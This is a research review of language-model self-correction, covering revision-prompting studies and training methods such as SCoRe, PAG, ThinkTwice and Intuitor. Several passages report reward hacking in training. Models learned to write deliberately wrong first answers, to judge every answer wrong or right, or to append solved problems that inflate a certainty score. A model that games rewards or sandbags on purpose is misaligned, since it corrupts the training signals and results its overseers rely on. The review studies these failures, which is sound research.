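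R1 did much better when it first restated the task as a general template, listing the variables and constraints, and then used the template to solve the problem again. Accuracy rose to 85.7 percent, with a fix rate of 80 percent and a break rate of 13 percent. Across this game and four other tests, R1's average score was 69 percent at first, 61 percent with Self-Refine and 72 percent with the template. The corresponding scores for o3-mini were 73, 70 and 78 percent. The wording of a revision request therefore still matters a great deal for reasoning models, as it did for the models of 2023.

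### When to accept a revision

Tianzhu Zhang published the broadest of these studies in September 2026. It covers 29 open-weight models and 82 model-test pairs. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim.

On BoolQ, Zhang also gave 11 models five instructions, ranging from strongly encouraging them to keep their answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it the least. Pushing the models harder to change their answers added more new errors than corrections.

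The effect of revision on the five R1-distilled models depended on the benchmark. All five lost accuracy on BoolQ, by up to 3 points, and gained on GSM8K, by 1.6 to 6.5 points. The GSM8K gains may not reflect error correction. The distilled Llama 8B scored only 54.6 percent before revising, far below its score on harder mathematics problems in the probe experiments. Its first traces may have been cut short, in which case the second turn gave it another chance to finish.

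Revision slightly lowered the accuracy of another reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on GSM8K. Its first attempts were 92.5 percent correct. When it revised them, it fixed 27 of 99 wrong answers and spoiled 31 of 1,220 right ones, a net loss of four. It was almost 11 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but improving accuracy required a ratio above 12 because right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than 12 to 1. Each trace was limited to 1,024 tokens, and the model reached that limit on 650 of its 1,319 first attempts and 546 of its revisions.

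Whether to accept revisions also depends on the cost of a new error. Zhang gives a formula for the value of a revision policy, compared with keeping every first answer:

value = F − λB − ηC

Here F is the share of all questions on which the policy corrects a wrong answer, B is the share on which it makes a right answer wrong, and C is the average added computation. The weight λ is the number of corrections needed to make up for one new error, and η is the weight given to computation. On GSM8K, the R1-distilled Qwen 14B corrected 130 answers and made 44 right answers wrong. If η is zero, revising every answer is therefore worthwhile as long as λ is less than about 3.

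Zhang evaluated only the case where λ is 1 and computation is free. For each model and test, a selection procedure chose whether to keep the first answers, accept all revisions, or revise only the answers picked by a classifier. The chosen policy still scored below the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases. A developer would need labelled examples to choose a policy, so the method relies on external feedback before deployment even if the revision itself does not.

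### The accuracy-correction paradox

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that more accurate models corrected a smaller share of their own errors, and calls this the "Accuracy-Correction Paradox". Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then showed each model its own wrong solutions and asked it to verify and correct them. The pattern might arise because the errors a more accurate model still makes are mostly difficult ones.

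| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Corrected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34% |

The difference is based on 30 errors by DeepSeek, and the intervals overlap. Three more corrections would have brought DeepSeek's correction rate level with GPT-3.5's. The two weaker models together corrected about 28 percent of their errors. If DeepSeek's true rate were the same, it would correct five or fewer of 30 errors about 12 percent of the time.

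Another of Li's results is harder to attribute to chance. Given up to three rounds to check their answers and solve again, GPT-3.5 corrected 68 percent of its errors and Haiku 61 percent, but DeepSeek only 20 percent. Li's explanation is that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading a problem, while weak models make more arithmetic slips.

This is plausible, but the evidence is poor. Each model classified its own errors, although Haiku recognized only 10 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong. The percentages given for DeepSeek's types of error (44, 33 and 22) also can't come from all 30 errors. Some of the 30 may be mistakes in the answer key, which no revision could fix.

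The comparison also doesn't separate the models' ability to correct answers from the difficulty of the questions, because each model revised a different set. A better test would use questions that both models got wrong, as *AhaPro* (2026) does for corrections within a trace, using Chinese picture puzzles. On 68 puzzles that two Qwen models both got wrong at first, one model corrected 4 and the other 10. This difference is still too small to support a general rule.

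Larger sets of results show no consistent relation between accuracy and fix rate. In Stav and colleagues' tests, Gemini Pro had the lowest fix rate on open-ended BBEH tasks, the highest on satisfiability, and a middling or high one elsewhere. In Tianzhu Zhang's GSM8K results, a model that started at 80 percent accuracy had a higher fix rate than models that started at 17 and 92 percent.

Li's study also tested no reasoning models and included no correct answers that revision could have made wrong. A later paper, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), nevertheless cites the paradox as a finding. The evidence better supports the simpler claim that weak models have more accuracy to gain. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), for example, small models kept correcting wrong answers over several rounds while making few right ones wrong, and explicit critique especially helped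 the weaker models.

### Whether little is left to gain

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case, in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, that reasoning models gain little from added correction because they already have correction mechanisms built in. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, applies 11 correction methods to commonsense, mathematics and programming tasks, with about 100 questions from each of seven datasets.

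This conclusion rests mainly on DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers count as a reasoning model because its later training drew on R1's reasoning, though by the usual definition it isn't one. V3 scored only 31 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so its small gain there wasn't due to a shortage of errors to correct.

QwQ, a reasoning model, gained on most of the datasets. But it started at 63 percent on GSM8K, far below an earlier version's score in Silver and colleagues' experiment, so its first answers probably had a problem with format or length. Tie and colleagues compare revision methods on only these two of the four models they class as reasoning models. For the other two, R1 and o3-mini, the main results include only first-answer scores.

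Limited room for improvement explains some results. Gemini Pro could gain at most three points on satisfiability, and it gained all three. But limited room can't explain the results on RefineBench, where every model failed at least 70 percent of the problems at first and still barely improved. Recent frontier models can improve when they have errors left to fix, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the SIRIS test. In *AhaPro*, Qwen 3.8 Max fixed 23 of 101 wrong answers within its traces and made 6 of 101 right answers wrong, while Gemini 3.5 Flash made no net gain.

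A long trace gives a reasoning model many chances to catch slips before it answers, so the errors that survive may come from a misunderstanding or missing knowledge. If the same model is asked to revise its answer, its second trace is likely to contain the same errors.

### Anchoring on the earlier answer

A model may also repeat an error because its earlier answer is in the input and influences the new reasoning trace. R1's behavior in later turns on RefineBench fits this explanation, since it mostly assessed its existing solution and rarely looked for another. *CCTU* provides some support from newer models. Turning on the reasoning mode improved correction for four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it for some others, a decline the paper attributes to models persisting with a wrong approach during long reasoning.

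The experiments by Wan and colleagues suggest that a model can correct its errors even when it sees its earlier answer. Both Self-Refine and the template method included that answer in the input, yet R1 corrected far more errors with the template. The two methods differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring. Removing the earlier answer isn't enough by itself, since the small models that retried with only a hint still improved little.

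Anchoring also predicts that a model will change too little, so it can't explain why R1 lost 43 percent of the criteria it had met, or why Haiku replaced nearly all of its clues in Codenames. A direct test would be to give a model the same question and number of tokens with and without its earlier answer, then compare the fix and break rates.

### Training without a second turn

The reinforcement learning behind R1's reasoning rewarded one complete output per question, so the model never had to return to an answer it had already submitted. This reward did not train it to keep a right answer when a user asks for another look, or to start again when the answer is wrong.

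This would explain why R1 reflects at length while solving a problem but much less while reviewing its solution. It is also consistent with both kinds of failure, because a model without such training could be too reluctant to change its answer under one prompt and too willing under another. R1's success with explicit feedback fits too, since users often ask models to add missing content, which is a different task from deciding alone whether a finished answer needs changing.

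The explanation is harder to test on closed models, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have trained theirs on second turns without saying so. If the explanation is correct, training open models on the second turn should improve revision. *ThinkTwice* (2026) reports this result for two small models trained on both solving and refining.

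## Training a model to revise its own answers

If reasoning models revise poorly because their training covered only one answer per question, the natural remedy is to train them on the second answer too. Since September 2024, researchers have published several methods for doing this, all of which use an answer key during training to decide which answers to reward. In all but one, the trained model then revises without the key, so its corrections are intrinsic.

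### Why imitating corrections fails

The simplest approach is to fine-tune a model on examples in which a right answer follows a wrong one. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested two versions of this approach. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered problems from MATH and then revised its answers. One version, STaR, kept only the examples in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. The other, Pair-SFT, paired the model's wrong answers with right ones. The researchers also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone.

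The table gives the results on 500 test problems, with fix and break rates calculated from the published shares.

| Training examples | First answer | Second answer | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, plus right-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
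| Pair-SFT, plus right-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The basic STaR examples never showed a right first answer, and the model still changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Adding pairs in which both answers were right prevented most of this damage, but mainly by making the model less likely to change any answer. STaR's rate of correcting wrong answers fell by half, and Pair-SFT no longer changed any answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Kumar and colleagues call this behavior collapse. When they compared the wording of first and second answers, they found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits.

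The second problem is that the errors in the examples come from the model before training, and training changes which mistakes it makes. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from its earlier version but worse at correcting its own new answers.

The same thing happened with code. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success rate at repairing faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model, from 47.3 to 59.8 percent. But when the trained model revised its own programs on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, its accuracy fell from 56.1 to 54.3 percent.

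This helps explain why imitation failed while Tsui removed most of a model's blind spot with about 5,000 reasoning traces. Tsui tested mainly planted errors, and correcting those is more like repairing another model's program than finding one's own mistake.

### The two stages of SCoRe

Reinforcement learning solves the problem of outdated errors, because the model always practises on answers it has just written, but it doesn't prevent collapse, where the model stops changing its answers. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers became more accurate, but the difference between them didn't grow and the model soon collapsed. On the training problems, the model can earn this reward equally well by learning to correct its first answer or by learning to answer correctly at once and then repeat itself. The reward therefore doesn't favor correction, even though only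 correction helps when the model first gets a new problem wrong.

The SCoRe method has two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second answer and heavily penalizes the first answer for drifting from what the original model would write. The model can therefore increase its reward only a little by improving its first answers, so it has to improve its second ones. For mathematics, the weight on this penalty was 0.1, ten times that of the ordinary drift penalty.

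The second stage trains both answers. Let r₁ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r₂ do the same for the second. Apart from the ordinary drift penalty, the rewards are:

reward for the first answer = r₁

reward for the second answer = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

The term with α is a bonus for progress between the two attempts. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, which gives four cases:

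| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 + 10 × 0 = 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 + 10 × 0 = 0 |

With the bonus, a right second answer gets 11 more reward than a wrong one, whatever the first answer was. Without it, the difference would be 1. So the bonus doesn't change which second answer is best, but it gives the second attempt much more weight relative to the first attempt and the drift penalty.

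With the bonus, the two rewards add up to 11 when the model corrects a wrong answer, but only 2 when it is right both times. A model trained on the total could therefore earn more reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose.

SCoRe avoids this by crediting each answer only with its own reward, so a wrong first answer gets 0 even if the second answer corrects it. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ sets how much of a later reward counts toward an earlier action, and SCoRe sets it to 0. If γ were higher and the second answer were sure to be right, the first answer would be credited with γ(1 + α) if it was wrong and 1 + γ if it was right. Failing on purpose would then earn more reward whenever γα was greater than 1, which with α at 10 means any γ above 0.1. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, where failing on purpose doesn't earn more, and the model went back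 to leaving its answers unchanged.

### What SCoRe achieved

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash for mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro for code. The code model was trained on a different set of programming problems from the one used to test it.

| Test | Training | First answer | Second answer | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| MATH | SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
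| HumanEval | None | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| HumanEval | SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

Kumar and colleagues describe the result on MATH as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because revision lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points after it. As a share of all problems, 14.4 of the 15.6 points came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and the other 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers.

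The baseline was also unusually low. The instruction for the second attempt began "There might be an error in the solution above", and this kind of leading wording had made GPT-3.5 change correct answers. With Self-Refine prompts, the untrained model lost only one point.

The result on code is better evidence of correction, because most of the improvement came from fixing more of the wrong programs. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 12.2-point gain between the two attempts amounts to 20 programs.

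SCoRe also did better than independent attempts when both used the same number of outputs. On mathematics problems, a majority vote over 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each one once and then voting raised it by 10.5. Most of the 2023 studies lacked this comparison, though it counts outputs rather than computation, and a revision takes extra computation because the model also has to process the earlier answer.

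Removing either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain from revision. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only single answers, first answers reached 61.8 percent accuracy, but revision lowered it to 59.4. This supports the idea that R1 revises badly because its training had no second turn. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also observed that ordinary reinforcement learning can make later self-refinement worse, in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. To counter this, they trained the model on solving and refining together, but they gave it outside critiques.

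SCoRe is now mainly of historical interest. It appeared in the same month as o1, and its Gemini models did not produce the long traces of a reasoning model. It also trained the model to revise only once, and when the model made ten attempts, accuracy rose only slightly after the second. Later researchers kept rewarding the model's own second attempts but looked for simpler ways to prevent collapse.

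### Solving and checking inside one response

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), published a month after R1, trains a model to alternate between solving and checking in a single response. If the model judges its solution wrong, it solves the problem again, and if it judges the solution right, it ends the response. As in R1, the corrections happen before the user sees an answer, but each attempt in *S²R* is a complete solution followed by an explicit verdict.

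Training begins with the model imitating examples of self-correction. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the researchers built 3,111 examples. Each contains up to three of the model's own wrong solutions, with a check after each one that identifies it as wrong, and ends with a correct solution. Examples for harder problems include more wrong solutions. The model isn't trained on the text of the wrong solutions, so it learns to write the checks and the correct solution but not the mistakes. R1-Zero's reward, by contrast, reinforced a mistake along with its correction.

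Ma and colleagues compared two ways for a model to check an answer. It can solve the problem again and see whether the answers match, or examine the answer from another angle without solving the problem again. Solving again gave more accurate verdicts overall but missed more errors. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it caught 56.7 percent of wrong first answers, compared with 68.0 percent for the other method. A second solution tends to follow the first, including its mistakes, so the researchers built their examples from the other kind of check.

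They expected imitation to teach only the form of self-correction and used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems to make it work. They tried two kinds of reward:

- The outcome reward is +1 if the last solution in the response is right and −1 if it is wrong.
- The step reward gives every solution +1 or −1 for being right or wrong, and every check +1 or −1 for its verdict.

With step rewards, the procedure compares each step with others that have the same history. For example, it compares a second solution with other second solutions that also followed a wrong answer and a check that caught it. Otherwise a second attempt at a hard problem would look bad next to a first attempt at an easy one.

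Neither reward encourages the model to fail first. Under the outcome reward, a right first solution earns as much as a right third one, so a deliberate mistake only adds risk. Under the step reward, the model loses a point for each wrong solution, and a later success doesn't restore it.

The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and the average over seven mathematics tests.

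| Model | Training | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 51.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Examples | 81.6% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Examples, then step rewards | 83.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Examples, then outcome reward | 84.4% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Examples | 49.6% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Examples, then step rewards | 53.6% | 38.2% |
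| Llama-3.1-8B | Examples, then outcome reward | 55.0% | 40.3% |

The rise from 51.0 to 81.6 percent is poor evidence of self-correction, because Liu and colleagues found that this Qwen model's scores depend heavily on the prompt, and its developers' own instruction-tuned version scores 83.2 percent without S²R. Llama's further gain of 5.4 points on MATH500 from the outcome reward is more informative, because Llama had gained almost nothing from the examples.

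Ma and colleagues also found that both kinds of reinforcement learning made the Qwen model correct notably more of its wrong first answers and spoil fewer of its right ones. Step rewards improved the accuracy of the checks more, while the outcome reward consistently made the model better at catching wrong solutions and at approving only right ones, the two abilities that most affect the final answer. The training also helped in other subjects. On StrategyQA, which asks questions that need several facts, accuracy rose from 61.1 to 90.8 percent, although most of this gain again came with the examples.

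The main results count a response as one answer even if it contains four attempts, so they don't show whether S²R would beat a majority vote that used the same amount of computation.

### Revising only after a failed check

SCoRe always has the model write a second answer, so the model must decide whether to change anything as it writes. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) makes this decision a separate step. After the model solves a problem, a fixed prompt has it check the solution and end with a verdict of "correct" or "wrong". The model tries again only if the verdict is "wrong". The method starts from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and needs neither imitation examples nor SCoRe's first stage.

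In training, the model gets a reward of 1 for each solution or verdict that is correct according to the answer key. A second solution also gets SCoRe's progress bonus, with α set to 1. As in SCoRe, each turn is credited only with its own reward. Jiang and colleagues also tested other arrangements, and the model learned to exploit each of them.

When the reward for checking its own answer also included the rewards from later turns, the model began to judge every answer wrong, because doing so triggered another attempt whose reward counted toward the check. When training rewarded only the last output, the model judged every answer right and so never revised.

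The third case shows that models do learn to weaken their first answers. Jiang and colleagues removed the reward for the first solution but let it share in the reward for the check. The model then wrote arbitrary first answers, earned the reward for recognizing them as wrong, and tried to solve the problem only in its second attempt. Final accuracy still rose normally, so the final answers alone would not have revealed this behavior.

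The table compares the methods' results on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over 32 responses to each problem. Jiang and colleagues wrote their own version of SCoRe because the original code isn't public.

| Training | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 52.4% |
| Reward for a single answer | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Reward for two answers | 62.1% | 64.0% |
| SCoRe | 61.9% | 63.9% |
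| PAG | 62.2% | 65.2% |

PAG scored highest, but only by about one point. Simply rewarding two answers did as well as SCoRe, even though the model changed its answers less and less often during training. Unlike in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, training on single answers didn't make revision harmful, so leaving out the second turn does not hurt every model equally.

We can estimate limits on the trained model's fix and break rates from the paper's figures on how well it judges its answers. The model recognized 91.2 percent of its right answers and 65.8 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 first answers, about 62.2 are right and 37.8 are wrong, so it revises about 5.5 right answers and 24.9 wrong ones. It can break at most those 5.5 right answers, a break rate of no more than 8.8 percent. Since accuracy rises by 3 points, it must fix between 3.0 and 8.5 wrong answers, a fix rate of 8 to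 22 percent.

So the model detects about two-thirds of its errors but repairs at most about a third of those it detects. In the 2023 experiments, models failed mostly because they approved their wrong answers. After this training, finding a better answer is harder than detecting an error, at least for a small model on these problems.

Before training, the same model recognized only 4.4 percent of its wrong answers, but comparing against that figure probably overstates the improvement. The untrained model also recognized only 52.9 percent of its right answers. Both rates could be this low only if it often failed to end with a usable verdict or judged its right answers more harshly than its wrong ones. Training may therefore have partly taught it the required wording.

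Jiang and colleagues compared K solutions, each with one round of self-correction, against majority voting over 2K separate solutions. Correction at K = 8 beat plain voting at K = 32. The comparison slightly favors correction, because every solution also needs a check. By the figures above, the model revises about 30 percent of its solutions, so each one takes an average of 2.3 outputs instead of 2. That difference is far too small to explain a fourfold advantage.

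The model also wrote several solutions and kept the one it judged most likely to be right. This beat majority voting by about 1 point on MATH500 and 1.5 points on the 2024 AIME. The extra computation matters more here, because checking every solution roughly doubles the number of outputs, and a majority vote over twice as many solutions might close such a small gap.

All the models had at most 8 billion parameters and wrote at most 4,096 tokens per turn. Jiang and colleagues leave larger models and long chains of thought to later work.

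### One reward for both solving and refining

*ThinkTwice*, published in April 2026, has the simplest reward of these methods, with no progress bonus and no reward for checking. It uses no imitation examples. It trains with GRPO, the algorithm that trained R1-Zero, and alternates between two kinds of training step.

In the first step, the model writes eight solutions to each problem, and GRPO rewards the right ones. The procedure then picks one of the eight at random. In the second step, the model receives this solution and a request to review and improve it, which doesn't reveal whether the solution was right. The model writes eight refined versions, and GRPO again rewards those that end in the right answer.

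This design removes the incentive to fail on purpose, because the two steps update the model separately and the reward for refining never counts toward the first solution. It also teaches the model when to leave an answer alone. If the chosen solution was right and all eight refinements keep it right, their rewards are equal and nothing changes. If one refinement spoils it, that version gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, so a rare mistake has a strong effect. A rare success does too, because a single refinement that repairs a wrong solution gets +2.65.

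The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B on the 7,500 training problems from MATH. The table shows pass@4 (the chance that at least one of four answers is right) on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and the average pass@4 over five tests.

| Model | Training | AIME, first | AIME, refined | Average, first | Average, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 29.2% | 45.3% | 56.0% | 64.1% |
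| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 39.1% | 48.9% | 62.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | ThinkTwice | 44.1% | 60.4% | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| OLMo3-7B | None | 32.8% | 39.3% | 58.7% | 63.4% |
| OLMo3-7B | GRPO | 39.4% | 46.0% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| OLMo3-7B | ThinkTwice | 39.2% | 49.3% | 64.2% | 69.4% |

With Qwen, ThinkTwice beat GRPO on AIME by 5 points before refinement and 11.5 points after it. With OLMo, it beat GRPO only after refinement, by about 3 points.

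Refinement already raised the untrained Qwen model's AIME score by 16.1 points. The gain fell to 9.9 points with ordinary GRPO training and was 16.3 with ThinkTwice. So ThinkTwice seems mainly to have improved the first attempt while preserving the benefit of a second, rather than creating a new ability to refine. Getting about the same gain from a higher starting point is still impressive, because fewer errors remain and they are likely to be harder.

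The researchers also tracked fix and break rates on the training problems. ThinkTwice's fix rate stayed above the GRPO model's throughout training and peaked around the middle. In the second half, ThinkTwice's break rate fell nearly to zero, while the GRPO model's stayed more than five times that of the best ThinkTwice version. The ThinkTwice model had many wrong solutions to practise fixing early on, and later it mostly practised preserving right ones.

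In one printed example, the model has to simplify a long fraction of products in terms of n. Partway through training, it factors the terms correctly but then only tries small values of n, and its last result is 85, the value for n = 3. When it refines this solution, it keeps the factoring, notices that neighboring terms cancel, and reaches the general formula, 8n² + 4n + 1.

Other gains may occur because a second turn gives the model more room to finish. Each output was limited to 3,000 tokens, which is short for AIME problems, so some of the improvement would probably disappear with a higher limit. In another example, about the area of an octagon, the first solution has the right plan but never reaches a final answer, and the refinement completes the calculation. The researchers list this kind of completion as one of three recurring patterns. The extra room would also help explain why the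 untrained model gained so much.

A test that paired different models gives better evidence that refinement itself improved. Each model refined solutions by every other model, and the one trained with ThinkTwice scored highest no matter which model had written the first solution. Its advantage therefore doesn't come only from starting with better answers.

*ThinkTwice* doesn't compare refinement with majority voting or extra attempts at equal compute. Four refined answers take eight outputs, so pass@4 after refinement should be compared with at least pass@8 before it. Pass@4 also counts a problem as solved if any of the four answers is right, even if the model can't identify which one. The results thus show that ThinkTwice is a better training method than GRPO, but not that users should use extra compute to refine answers rather than generate new ones.

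Training with this method takes only slightly longer than with GRPO. Over 300 steps on two graphics processors, it took 9.42 hours, compared with 9.15 for GRPO, and it reached its best version sooner.

### Sharing credit between attempts

SCoRe, PAG and ThinkTwice don't reward the first answer for the success of a later one. This prevents the model from learning to give a wrong first answer so that it can correct it later, but it ignores how the attempts combine. If the second attempt usually succeeds, improving the first adds little to the final result. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) derives how much credit each attempt should get when the goal is to succeed within K attempts.

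In their setting, unlike the others, a checker with the answer key gives the model a pass or fail result after each attempt, in testing as well as in training. The process stops at the first success. This feedback is external, so the corrections aren't intrinsic. The break rate is zero by design because the model never revises a right answer, and the fix rate is the success rate of the attempts that follow a failure.

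With two attempts, let p₁ be the chance that the first succeeds and p₂ the chance that the second succeeds after the first has failed. The chance of overall success is:

P = p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂

If p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.5, P is 0.8. Raising p₁ by 10 points raises P by 5 points, because the second attempt would have solved half of those problems anyway. Raising p₂ by 10 points raises P by 4 points, because only 40 percent of problems reach the second attempt.

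The usual procedure rewards every attempt for the final result, so a wrong first attempt gets credit whenever the second one succeeds. Rewarding each attempt for its own result avoids this but overvalues the first attempt. In the example, a 10-point improvement in p₁ counts as 10 points instead of 5. The second attempt's reward needs no adjustment, because that attempt occurs in only 40 percent of the training runs, which already gives it the right influence.

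The calibrated method multiplies the training signal for attempt i by the estimated chance that all later attempts would fail:

wᵢ = (1 − pᵢ₊₁)(1 − pᵢ₊₂) … (1 − p_K)

In the example, the first attempt gets a weight of 0.5 and the last attempt always gets a weight of 1. The procedure estimates these chances from the other outputs for the same problem, so it needs no second network.

Ildiz and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on MATH and on finding paths through mazes. When the model had two attempts, training with the calibrated weights gave the highest overall success on MATH and reached high accuracy sooner on small mazes. Most of the advantage came from better second attempts. The model trained with a reward for each attempt's own result had the best first attempts and needed the fewest retries. The MATH results come from one training run per method, while the results for two of the maze sizes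 are averages of five runs.

Calibration never rewards a wrong first answer, but if second attempts almost always succeed, the weight on the first falls close to zero, and little keeps first answers from getting worse. That is acceptable when a checker is always available and retries take little compute. The uncalibrated weights would be better for a user who reads only the first answer.

The experiments compare ways of sharing credit, all with the same number of attempts. They don't include independent attempts tested by the same checker, so we can't tell how much the model gains from seeing its failed solution rather than from just trying again.

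The mathematical argument doesn't settle that question either. The proof that the calibrated weights give the right training signal on average assumes that each attempt depends only on the problem and the number of earlier attempts, not on their content. A model that learns from its failed attempts violates this assumption, so for such a model the calibrated weights are an approximation. Ildiz and colleagues also derive exact weights that don't need the assumption, but these require the chance of eventual success after every possible history of attempts, which is impractical to compute.

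## Using the model's own judgement as the training reward

SCoRe and the methods that followed it need an answer key during training, but most tasks people give language models don't have one. Guo and colleagues name this as a limit of the method behind R1, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable reward, which is hard to build for tasks such as writing. Developers can train a separate grader, as some have for mathematical proofs, or they can use the model's own judgement as the reward. That judgement would take little effort to obtain, and it might still work on problems too hard for people to grade.

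### Rewarding certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor. It uses GRPO but replaces the comparison with a known answer by a score for how certain the model was as it wrote:

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V pᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the output, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability the model gave to token j at position i.

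Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 0.25, every logarithm is log(4 × 0.25) = log 1 = 0, so the score is 0. If it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the score is −(log 3.88 + 3 log 0.04)/4 = 2.08. GRPO then makes the more certain outputs more likely.

Self-certainty depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens, so a high score doesn't always mean that the model strongly favors one token. If the model gives two tokens nearly equal probabilities of 0.5 and 0.498, and the others 0.001 each, the score rises to 2.42. Entropy instead treats this second case as less certain, at 0.71 compared with 0.17 for the first.

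The table compares Intuitor with GRPO, which used an answer key. Both were trained on the same 7,500 MATH problems. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Reward | GSM8K | MATH | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No training | 75.1% | 67.4% | 22.0% |
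| Qwen2.5-14B | Answer key | 91.7% | 75.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Self-certainty | 92.3% | 77.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No training | 68.8% | 43.6% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Answer key | 71.4% | 49.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Self-certainty | 72.3% | 47.6% | 13.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | No training | 69.1% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Answer key | 71.0% | 37.4% | 2.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Self-certainty | 71.0% | 37.2% | 2.8% |

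Using self-certainty as the reward worked about as well as using the answer key, including on two models from outside the Qwen family, Llama and OLMo, which had already been trained to follow instructions. When Zhao and colleagues tried the base version of Llama, its accuracy stayed near zero, probably because it hadn't been trained on the chat format.

The reward was also easy to exploit under some conditions. When a frozen copy of the original model scored the outputs, the model in training learned after about 100 steps to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This exploit did not appear when the current model scored its own outputs. But with the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B also began to answer unrelated problems, and Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt and lower the learning rate.

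### Rewarding the most common answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on majority voting. The model answers each question 64 times, and TTRL treats the most common answer as correct. Outputs that agree with it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

The table works through three cases with 16 outputs each. The right answer is 27, and the most common wrong answer is 15.

| Votes | Rewards that match the answer key | Advantage of "27" | Advantage of "15" |
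|---|---|---|---|
| 7 for 27, 4 for 15, 5 scattered | 16 of 16 | +1.13 | −0.88 |
| 5 for 27, 9 for 15, 2 scattered | 2 of 16 | −1.13 | +0.88 |
| 1 for 27, 3 for 15, 12 scattered | 12 of 16 | −0.48 | +2.08 |

If the most common answer is correct, the vote gives exactly the same rewards as an answer key, but if it is wrong, training makes the model give that wrong answer more often.

Zuo and colleagues use situations like the third case to explain why their method works on hard problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME problems, the most common answer was right for only 37 percent of them, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. Most outputs were wrong in different ways, so they did not match the wrong label and correctly received a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "Lucky Hit".

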